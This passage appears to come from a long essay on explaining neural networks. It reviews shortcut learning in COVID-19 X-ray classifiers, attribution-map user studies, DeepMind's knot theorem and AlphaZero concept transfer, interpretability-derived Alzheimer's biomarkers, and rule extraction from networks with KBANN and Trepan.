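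The explanation identified a cause of the failures, which made it possible to predict how the networks would behave at hospitals where nobody had tested them. For example, a hospital whose side markers resemble those in the positive collection should get too many false alarms, and a change in how technicians position patients could change the diagnoses. The 1995 argument was that explanations would provide this kind of foresight. But the researchers had only two datasets and had already seen the networks fail on both, so they didn't test such predictions on a third group of hospitals.

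The explanation also showed that the external scores might be too high. Patient position differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both datasets, so a network that used it would also score higher on the external test. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either dataset. If more men than women tested positive in both, a network could do better than guessing without detecting disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the shared shortcuts contributed to the external scores.

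They therefore argue that explanation should be a prerequisite for using such networks in hospitals. Their best evidence is the shared shortcuts, since an external test can miss them. More varied external tests might also expose them, but only if someone finds a hospital where the shortcut fails, and that hospital is much easier to choose once the shortcut is known.

Simpler checks would have revealed much of the problem. Averaging all the images in each collection, which required no network, produced four blurry pictures that plainly showed differences in the markers and borders. Earlier research had found that text on X-rays could mislead networks that detect pneumonia, so someone could have tried swapping the markers without seeing an attribution map. According to the Allen School, the researchers suspected shortcuts before they started because of how the published datasets had been put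 together.

Knowing why a network fails doesn't necessarily show developers how to fix it. They could cover the side markers, but the network could still use the borders and shoulders. Another common remedy is to train the network to ignore the source of an image. That fails here because the source matches the diagnosis perfectly, so the network would also lose its ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing the training images in the same way as images of the patients the network will diagnose.

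The failure probably harmed few patients, if any. DeGrave told the Allen School it was "safe to assume" that clinical use of the networks was rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### A tag on horse photographs

The COVID-19 researchers had good reason to suspect a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one that had gone unnoticed in a popular set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source, usually in the lower left corner. A classifier trained on the photographs recognised horses with excellent test accuracy, but its attribution maps mostly highlighted that corner. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened its "horse" decisions, and adding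 the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

This classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of opaque model than a neural network. Its attributions came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works on both. The method passes the output score backwards, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed, so that the pixels' attributions add up to the original score.

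People first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps, which is slow work. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a method that sorts the maps automatically:

1. Calculate an attribution map for every image of a class, such as "horse".
2. Group the maps by similarity, using a clustering method that also indicates how many distinct groups there are.
3. Have a person look at typical maps from each group and decide whether the classifier is using a sensible feature.

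For horses, the method found four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other signs of riding. In the other two it used the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The method found the tags without being given any information about them, though the researchers already knew about them by then.

The better evidence for the method is a shortcut that people had missed. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also trained a neural network on the photographs and looked through its maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with aeroplanes. The clustering showed that the network recognised aeroplanes in several very different ways. One relied on the padding, the strips that a program adds at the borders to make each picture square. For aeroplanes, these strips were usually plain blue, like the sky. When the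 researchers changed how the program filled in the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

This fits the 1995 argument much more closely than the COVID-19 study does. The researchers had no reason to suspect the padding, and once they knew about it, they could predict that changing how the images were prepared would affect the answers. An external test using images prepared the same way would probably have missed the problem.

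### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether ordinary users of attribution maps can do the same. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), they placed every bird in a set of photographs against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures could tell the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time with no animal present, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tried correctly highlighted the background.

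They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a program that recognises dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the program for sale. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network, and 2, 2 and 3 for a network that relied on backgrounds.

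So two of the methods made people more doubtful. Most participants also said that the maps for the faulty network did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants were more firmly against a network trained on wrong labels, which got median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. They judged that network mostly by its visibly wrong predictions. Relying on wrong predictions is a problem for detecting shortcuts, because a network that uses a shortcut usually gives correct answers until the circumstances change.

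In the 2020 experiment, the shortcut was visible in the pictures people looked at. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the task more realistic in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a shortcut in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a network as faulty if adding the planted feature to other images switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

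When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the maps of faulty networks highlighted it fairly well. Someone who doesn't know about a tag may look only at images without one. On those images, three of the four attribution methods produced maps for the faulty networks that only weakly resembled those of a sound network. These differences did not point to a tag, and a hospital would not have a sound network for comparison.

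The maps also raised false alarms, often highlighting a tag that the network did not use. A highlighted marker is therefore a reason to run a test such as DeGrave's swap, not proof of a shortcut. With the blurred background, the methods were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The 2022 paper also reports a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. One was an attribution map. Another, concept testing, measures how much a named concept, such as "hospital tag", affects the output. The third listed the training images that had most influenced the prediction. These are the median ratings on the same five-point scale:

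| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept testing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, explanations lowered their median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. This benefit is too small to rely on for keeping a bad network out of a hospital. Only people who had both a warning and concept testing clearly rejected the faulty network. Concept testing requires someone to name the concept first, so it can confirm a suspicion but is unlikely to reveal an unsuspected shortcut.

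*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to measure how well different types of explanation do this. The two positions are compatible if explanations contain signs of a shortcut that people overlook. This happened in the aeroplane case, where the evidence was in maps that researchers had already inspected. Janizek similarly told the Allen School that the COVID-19 networks might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over many images.

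The experiments also may not have tested the kind of "experienced user" meant in the 1995 argument. Many participants had some experience of machine learning, but a radiologist who knew how a hospital labels its X-rays might have noticed a suspicious tag much sooner. The COVID-19 researchers had that sort of knowledge, because two of them were training as doctors and the team knew where the images came from.

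### Looking for shortcuts in the data

Attribution maps show which parts of an image a network relies on, which is little help if the shortcut isn't in any particular place. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image. Like the blur that the maps failed to reveal, differences between scanners can affect a whole image, for example by making it sharper.

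*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to find such differences without explaining the diagnostic network. It uses "shortcut detectives", models that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a sharpness detective can separate the positives from the negatives in a collection of COVID-19 X-rays better than chance, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that collection. The method detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists put together, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

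A clean result rules out only the properties tested, and only for that combination of images. One of the three clean collections came from BIMCV, the project that supplied the positive images for Dataset II. DeGrave and colleagues had paired those with negative images from PadChest, and pairing two collections can create shortcuts that neither has alone.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a tool that automates more of the routine checking. It calculates statistics for large collections of X-rays and suggests which images people should check by hand. According to the paper, shortcuts largely explain the lack of clinically viable COVID-19 models a year into the pandemic, and adding more data does not necessarily help.

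These tools can find a shortcut before anyone trains a network, when it is easiest to fix, but they can't show whether a particular network will use it. The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues trained on the horse photographs could have used the same tags as the Fisher vector classifier, but its maps highlighted the horse and rider. When the researchers cut out the tag, its output hardly changed. Checking the photographs alone would have raised the same concern about both models, although only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tags.

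## Finding relationships nobody had noticed: a theorem about knots and new ideas in chess

The tag on the horse photographs was a real pattern in the data, but it did not interest anyone studying horses. A network might just as easily learn a pattern that specialists have missed and would like to know about. Explaining the network could then show them that pattern, which was the 1995 argument for using networks to explore data.

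Researchers at the AI company DeepMind have tried this in mathematics and chess, where discoveries are easier to check than in most fields.

### What a knot's signature and geometry measure

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if you can turn one into the other without cutting the string. To tell knots apart, mathematicians calculate invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however you pull the string.

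Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, a whole number that mathematicians calculate from a surface whose edge is the knot. Others come from geometry. The space around most knots has exactly one natural hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Lengths and volumes in that geometry are therefore invariants of the knot.

Three of these lengths turned out to matter. They are measured on the tube you get by thickening the string to a certain standard size. The tube's surface is flat in the hyperbolic geometry, so you can cut it open and lay it out as a parallelogram. One side runs the whole length of the knot, and the other goes once around the tube. The first side, placed along a horizontal axis, has length λ. The second side usually leans, so we describe it by how far it goes sideways (a) and how far it goes up (b).

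In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) started from the hunch that a knot's geometry and algebra were related in some undiscovered way. According to DeepMind (2021), no existing theory had suggested the link they found.

### Ranking the inputs

They calculated about a dozen geometric invariants for roughly 2.7 million knots and trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the signature from them. On held-out knots, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it was wrong, it was off by only 2, the smallest possible error because knot signatures are always even. This was good evidence that the invariants and the signature were related, but it did not show how.

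The researchers then ranked the inputs with a simple attribution formula. The score for input i is

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here L is the network's error on a knot, and ∂L/∂xᵢ is the rate at which that error changes when input i changes slightly. If raising λ increases the error on one knot at a rate of 2 and reduces it on another at a rate of 4, the score for λ is the average of 2 and 4, which is 3. Without the absolute value, the two effects would partly cancel. This score covers the whole collection of knots, unlike Expected Gradients, the method DeGrave and colleagues applied to X-rays, which explains one prediction at a time.

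The inputs λ, a and b scored highest. A high score shows only that the network is sensitive to an input, so the researchers trained a new network on those three inputs alone. The new network did as well as the original, which meant the other inputs had added almost nothing.

A plot of the signature against a, with each point coloured according to λ, suggested a way to combine the three numbers into one. The researchers named it the natural slope:

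slope = λ × a / (a² + b²)

The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle, and it moves away from zero as the parallelogram leans. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%, so one short formula captured what the network had learned about the signature.

The slope is usually close to twice the signature. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the figures for two knots:

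| Knot | λ | a | b | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot (6 crossings) | 3.93 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 (12 crossings) | 27.72 | −1.28 | 0.51 | −18.61 | −16 |

### A conjecture, its failure and a theorem

The researchers first conjectured that the gap between these two numbers is never much larger than the volume of the space around the knot. In symbols, for some constants c₁ and c₂ and every hyperbolic knot K,

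|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ × vol(K) + c₂

where σ is the signature. Several large data sets agreed with this. But the researchers then built about 36,000 unusual knots, from braids of four to six strands, in order to break the conjecture, and some of them did.

The mathematical paper shows why the conjecture fails. When three neighbouring strands that run in the same direction are given more and more full twists, each twist in the long run lowers the slope by 9 and the signature by 4. Twice the signature therefore falls by only 8, and the gap between it and the slope grows by 1 with every twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are, so no choice of constants makes the conjecture true. Neither the census of small knots nor the random sample had revealed this. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that what their method finds in a sample holds only for knots of the kind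 sampled.

The repaired version adds another geometric invariant, the injectivity radius, which had also scored fairly high in the attribution ranking. It measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. Roughly, it is the radius of the largest ball that fits at the tightest point without overlapping itself. The researchers proved that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

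|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

Repeated twisting shrinks the injectivity radius, so the right-hand side now grows along with the gap. For most knots the radius is not especially small, so the bound is useful. A c of 0.234 was enough for every knot the researchers calculated, and they suggest that 0.3 may be enough for all knots.

The proof doesn't involve the network. It divides the space around the knot into tetrahedra small enough to fit where the space is narrow, so their number is at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³. It then builds a surface from these pieces. The number of times the surface's edge winds around the tube is the even number nearest to the slope. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland gives the signature from any such surface. The signature is half the slope, with an error that depends on how complicated the surface is, and the number of tetrahedra limits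 this complexity. Davies and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the injectivity radius with correction terms for certain short loops.

A proof covers every hyperbolic knot, including those nobody has sampled, so it no longer matters whether the network's correct predictions had a sound basis, or that it was wrong 22% of the time.

### Did it take a neural network?

Ernest Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that the network played a small part in this. People chose the inputs, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. The network and its attributions showed only that three of a dozen numbers were enough to predict the signature fairly well. Davis thinks conventional statistics or a support vector machine would have suited the problem better than a network with 200,000 weights, because there were so few inputs, the relationship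 was simple and there were millions of examples.

Davis did not try these alternatives, and the simplest, a table of correlations, might have failed. A knot's mirror image has the opposite signature and the opposite a, but the same λ and b. In a collection with equal numbers of knots and their mirror images, the signature therefore has no overall correlation with λ, even though λ matters a great deal. The table would have revealed a but missed λ and b. However, a method that allows inputs to interact, such as a random forest, would probably have found all three with no more effort than the network took.

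Relationships of this kind seem easy to overlook. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) describes an automated search for relationships among two or more invariants. Relationships that need several invariants at once turned out to be uncommon or subtle. The paper calls the signature theorem perhaps the most impressive result so far from using machine learning to study the structure of knots.

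*KAN* (2024) presents a type of network that people can convert into a formula, and applies it to the same problem with 17 invariants. The formula uses only a and λ, but it is right for 77.8% of test knots, about as often as the slope, so accuracy alone would not have singled out the slope. The mathematicians chose the slope because it has a geometric meaning, and the proof relies on that meaning.

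Davis is more impressed by a second result in the DeepMind paper, about ways of rearranging a set of objects. Each pair of rearrangements in the study has a graph, with up to 362,880 nodes, and a short polynomial. A 40-year-old conjecture holds that the graph determines the polynomial. A network learned to predict the polynomials, and attribution showed that one type of edge was unexpectedly common in the parts of the graph that most affected its predictions. This led the researchers to find a way of splitting the graph in two and prove a formula for calculating the polynomial from the parts. In 2021 the result did not yet prove the full conjecture, because the proof covered only one way of splitting each graph. But the case for using a network is much stronger here, because with inputs this large nobody could have listed a few candidate numbers and compared them by ordinary statistics.

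### Concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. It combines a network that evaluates positions and suggests moves with a search through possible continuations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), describes an attempt to find chess ideas in the network that people don't have, and to teach them to grandmasters. Earlier work, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had shown that many familiar human concepts could be predicted from the network's internal values, although AlphaZero was trained without any human games.

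Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector, a list with one weight for each unit in a layer. They multiply each unit's output by its weight and add the results to get a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find a vector, they look for weights that give the line of play AlphaZero chose a higher score than a worse line from its search. Suppose a layer had only three units, with outputs of 5, 2 and 1 in the chosen line and 3, 2 and 4 in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the chosen line the higher score, 5 against 3.

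The real layers have thousands of units, and a single vector has to score the chosen line above several rejected lines at every step, or below them if the plan is meant to avoid something. Among such vectors, the method favours those made up mostly of zeros. The researchers took their positions from games in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, so that any concept they found would be one AlphaZero had learned late in training.

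Most of the vectors were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in the network's internal values, using AlphaZero's games and then human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

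Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The novelty filter compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it cannot rule out that a player has already had the idea. A grandmaster may understand a plan that rarely appears in recorded games.

### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts, and each grandmaster received a different set.

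| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper prints the last change as +6. That would fit a final score of 7 out of 16, and the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives this grandmaster's final score as 44%. Together, the four went from 25% to 47%.

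In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position. In one continuation, this allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". He went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four new ones.

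Another grandmaster seems not to have learned a concept about valuing space over material. This player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and did not change on three. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But these rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, which makes the result much less certain.

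The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. The grandmasters may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because the lesson encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared concept puzzles with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the concept puzzles worked better. They didn't make this comparison with people, so the study can't show that finding concepts inside the network taught the grandmasters more than ordinary study of AlphaZero's games would have. Players already learn from those games, and had noticed that AlphaZero tends to advance the pawns at the edges of the board without needing concept vectors to see it.

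*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists the chess study among the interpretability work with concrete and well-validated uses. That seems generous, since the study tested four people and its researchers call it a proof of concept. The study does suggest that an explanation can be useful without words. The researchers tried to describe some of the concepts but warned that their descriptions might be incomplete, whereas the puzzles let experts work out the ideas for themselves.

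Grandmasters could test the new ideas by playing out the positions against equally strong opponents and seeing whether the ideas helped them win. This would be a stronger test than agreement with AlphaZero because it would not depend on AlphaZero being right, though it would be weaker than a proof.

### From the network to the world

In most sciences, a relationship found inside a network can't be proved like a theorem or tried out in a game. Scientists have to test it by further observation or experiment, because the network may have learned something else that predicts equally well.

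For example, suppose gene A switches on both gene B and gene C. B and C are then active in the same cells, and a network can predict one from the other. A scientist who looks inside the network may find a strong link from B to C and conclude that B controls C, but switching off B in the laboratory would leave C unchanged. This is much like the shortcuts in the X-ray networks, except that the link between B and C is a real biological pattern that the scientist has misread.

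Researchers have run into this problem with networks trained on the gene activity of single cells. These networks' attention scores indicate how much a network draws on one gene when it processes another, and some researchers had hoped the scores would reveal which genes regulate which. But *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that the scores mostly reflect which genes are active together.

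*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes models that learned to predict the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's mechanics. Even a perfect explanation of such a model would not lead anyone to the law of gravity. Posner and colleagues conclude that "interpretability research is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They do report some success with networks trained on proteins, but the internal features researchers found there match binding sites and other structures that biologists could already recognise.

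*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats a mechanism inside a network as a source of precise hypotheses. Scientists should then test their predictions on new data or by experiment, independently of the original analysis and, where possible, without the network. The knot researchers did this when they built knots to disprove their own conjecture.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

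In January 2026 the company Goodfire published a biological hypothesis that came from examining a network called Pleiades, which has 7 billion weights. Another company, Prima Mente, had trained Pleiades on human DNA and on methylation, a chemical marking that helps control which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente then used blood samples from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's disease, to train a classifier that detects the disease from the network's internal values.

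Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers investigated what the classifier relied on. They first trained simple models to read particular properties from the network's internal values, and found that it represented both the methylation and the length of each fragment. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal values down into separate features, and ranked the features by attribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked methylation, but not fragment length, to Alzheimer's.

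To test the idea without Pleiades, they built a logistic regression from fragment lengths alone. They started with 2,478 candidate measurements and kept the 11 that proved useful most consistently when they resampled the training patients. They then tried the model on 25 people from a separate study:

| Measurements in the model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
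| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The external test makes this more than a description of the network. The combined model also did no better than guessing on patients with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it doesn't simply detect any kind of brain damage. But with only 25 people, the intervals are very wide and overlap a good deal, so fragment length may not be a better guide than methylation.

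As with the knots, the final model is so simple that someone could have found it without a large network. Cancer researchers were already using fragment length to detect tumours, and anyone with the blood data could have tried the same measurements for Alzheimer's. Goodfire's claim for its method is fairly modest. It says the method, which it calls "hypothesis triage", helped researchers decide which of many possible signals to test first.

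Goodfire also says that fragment length may reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. For example, if one clinic had stored its patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, the patients' DNA might have broken up more. Tests on larger groups were under way when Goodfire published its results. These can show whether the pattern recurs in patients from other clinics, but showing that Alzheimer's disease changes how the DNA breaks would require laboratory experiments.

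## Extracting rules for a knowledge base: reading DNA

The knot researchers explained a network to give mathematicians a new idea. Designers of expert systems wanted more if-then rules that a program could use directly. Interviewing specialists produced these rules slowly. A specialist may recognise an infection at a glance without being able to state a rule for it, and a rule that sounds right in an interview may fail on cases nobody thought to mention.

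At the end of the 1980s, Stephen Gallant built "connectionist expert systems", which used a network as the knowledge base. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field back to a routine Gallant wrote to extract rules from a simple network so that such a system could explain its conclusions. In 1991 Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed keeping the specialists' rules and training a network on examples to correct them, so the specialists only had to be roughly right.

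### Rules for finding promoters

DNA is a long string written in four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A promoter is a short stretch near the start of a gene, where the cell's machinery attaches before it copies the gene. Towell and Shavlik's main task was to decide whether a string of 57 letters from the bacterium *E. coli* contained a promoter. They also worked on splice junctions, which are the borders of stretches within a gene that don't code for protein. Many organisms have such stretches, and their cells cut them out of the copy.

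Biologists knew that promoters tend to have two characteristic patterns, about 10 and 35 letters before the point where copying starts. One rule matched TATAAT starting 14 letters before that point, at position −14, and another matched CTTGAC starting at position −37. To count as a promoter, a sequence had to match one of four patterns in each of the two regions and one of four patterns for the DNA's shape.

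These rules classified 50% of the promoter examples correctly, no better than tossing a coin. A similar set of rules for splice junctions classified 61% correctly. The promoter rules were much too strict because they required every letter of a pattern to match, and real promoters often differ from the textbook pattern by a letter or two.

### Turning the rules into a network

Towell and Shavlik's program, KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network), builds a network from the rules. Each conclusion becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a connection with a large weight. The program sets the thresholds so that the untrained network gives the same answers as the rules.

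A unit for A can encode the rule "if B and C, then A" with weights of 4 and a threshold of 6. It fires when both conditions hold (8) but not when only one does (4). A weight of −4 and a threshold of −2 can encode the condition "not H", because the total is 0 when H is false, which is above the threshold, and −4 when H is true, which is below it. If two rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own unit, and the unit for the conclusion fires when either of them does. KBANN also adds connections with very small weights from features that the rules leave out, so that training can strengthen these connections if the features turn out to matter.

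Ordinary training then adjusts the weights and thresholds. A unit that requires all six letters of TATAAT might start with six weights of 4 and a threshold of 22, so that five matching letters (20) don't make it fire. If training lowers the threshold to 15, any four matching letters will make it fire. Training can also weaken the connections from a rule that doesn't help, until the rule has no effect.

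The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (1990) lists results for 106 sequences. Researchers trained each method on 105 of them, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every sequence. KBANN made 4 mistakes, an ordinary network with one hidden layer made 8, a method from the biological literature made 12, a program that copied the answer from the most similar known sequences made 13, and a decision-tree learner made 19. The biologists' rules seem to have helped the network even though they were useless on their own, but the difference between 4 and 8 mistakes is small enough to be due to chance.

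### Reading the rules back

After training, the corrected knowledge is in the weights, but an expert system needs it as rules. An older method, Subset, searches each unit for combinations of connections that are enough to make it fire. There are too many combinations for a full search, and even a partial search tends to produce long, repetitive lists of rules. Towell and Shavlik noticed that these lists often contained M-of-N rules written out case by case, so they designed an algorithm that looks for M-of-N rules directly.

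The algorithm assumes that every unit still has the meaning it had in the original rules, so a label such as "minus-10 pattern" still applies. It also assumes that each unit is always almost fully on or off. Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that both assumptions held. An ordinary network, which starts from random weights, does not satisfy them.

They illustrate the algorithm with a unit that has seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights close to 6, and the other four have weights close to 1.

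1. **Group similar weights.** This gives one group of three inputs and one group of four.
2. **Average each group.** A, C and F now each have a weight of 6.1, and the others each have 1.1.
3. **Drop groups that don't matter.** The four small weights add up to only 4.4. If one of A, C and F is on, the total is at most 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is too low. If two of them are on, the total is at least 12.2, which is enough without any help. The small weights can never change the result, so the algorithm removes them.
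4. **Retrain the thresholds.** Averaging and dropping weights can shift the totals slightly, so the algorithm adjusts the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed.
5. **Write the rule.** The unit fires if 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are true) is more than 10.9.
6. **Simplify.** Since 10.9 / 6.1 is about 1.8, the rule becomes "at least 2 of A, C and F".

In this example, simple arithmetic shows that the small weights don't matter. For most units, the algorithm goes through the training examples and drops any group of weights that doesn't affect the result for any of them. This is quick, but it doesn't prove that the group is irrelevant for other inputs. Such proofs are hard, as the work on collision avoidance showed.

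### Nine rules from 3,000 connections

On new examples, the extracted M-of-N rules were at least as accurate as the networks they came from, for both promoters and splice junctions. They were clearly more accurate than the rules from Subset. On promoters, they were also more accurate than EITHER, a program that corrects rules without using a network.

In earlier tests, the extracted rules had been significantly more accurate than the networks. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the networks had learned accidental details of the training examples, and that averaging and dropping weights removed some of these. After they improved the training method to reduce this problem, the remaining differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

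The promoter network had about 3,000 connections, and the algorithm reduced it to nine rules. One of them recognises the pattern near position −10 if the sequence has:

- T at −13
- A at −12
- A or T at −11
- A at −10
- T at −8

This is the textbook pattern TATAAT, starting at −13, except that the third letter may be A or T and the fifth may be anything. A biologist could read this rule, check it against known promoters and enter it into an expert system.

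Some other rules are harder to read. One rule for the region near −35 gives 4 points for each letter that matches TTGAT between positions −35 and −31, adds or subtracts smaller amounts for certain other letters, and requires a total above 10. Three matches are therefore usually enough. Towell and Shavlik admit that their table of rules is "somewhat murky", but point out that biologists already used similar scoring tables.

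The extracted rules left out the DNA's shape. EITHER also dropped the rules about shape, so the omission probably reflects the data rather than a quirk of the network. Removing those rules would help a knowledge base as much as relaxing the patterns would.

Most of the improvement, however, didn't require training. When treated as M-of-N rules, which allow near matches, the biologists' original rules classify 93.4% of the 106 sequences correctly. That is 7 mistakes, one fewer than the ordinary network made. Someone would have had to think of relaxing the rules this way, but the biologists' scoring tables already allowed imperfect matches.

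### Trepan: growing a tree by asking questions

The M-of-N algorithm works only on networks built from rules, but Craven and Shavlik's Trepan works on any network because it needs only the network's outputs for the inputs it queries. Trepan grows a tree in which each branching point tests some property of the input.

Trepan first replaces the correct labels in the training data with the network's predictions, since the tree is meant to copy the network. It then chooses a question for each branching point. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples as it moves down the tree, because every question splits them into smaller groups. To avoid this, Trepan makes up new inputs that satisfy all the answers given so far and uses the network to classify them. It considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question. It draws the value of each feature in a new input separately from the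 range in the training data, so it may combine values that never occur together in reality.

Trepan starts with the best question about a single feature. It then tries to improve the question by turning it into an M-of-N test, adding one condition at a time. For example, it may change "at least 2 of A and B" into "at least 2 of A, B and C".

To decide which part of the tree to extend next, Trepan calculates

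priority = share of inputs that reach this point × (1 − fidelity at this point)

If 40% of inputs reach one point and the tree agrees with the network on 95% of them, the priority is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A point that 10% of inputs reach, with 70% agreement, has a priority of 0.03, so Trepan extends it first. Trepan stops extending a branch when the network gives the same answer for nearly all the inputs that reach it. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, Trepan also stopped growing the tree at 15 branching points.

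The heart-disease results were one of four tests. These are the other three:

| Data set | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters (468 sequences) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA (20,000 sequences) | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Party of members of Congress, from their votes (435 members) | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

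In each case, the tree extracted from the network was more accurate than the one learned directly from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. The biggest gain was in size. For protein-coding DNA, Trepan's tree had 10 branching points, compared with 155 for the tree learned from the data. This is a reason to train a network first when the goal is a small and fairly accurate set of rules.

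### Should the rules copy the network's mistakes?

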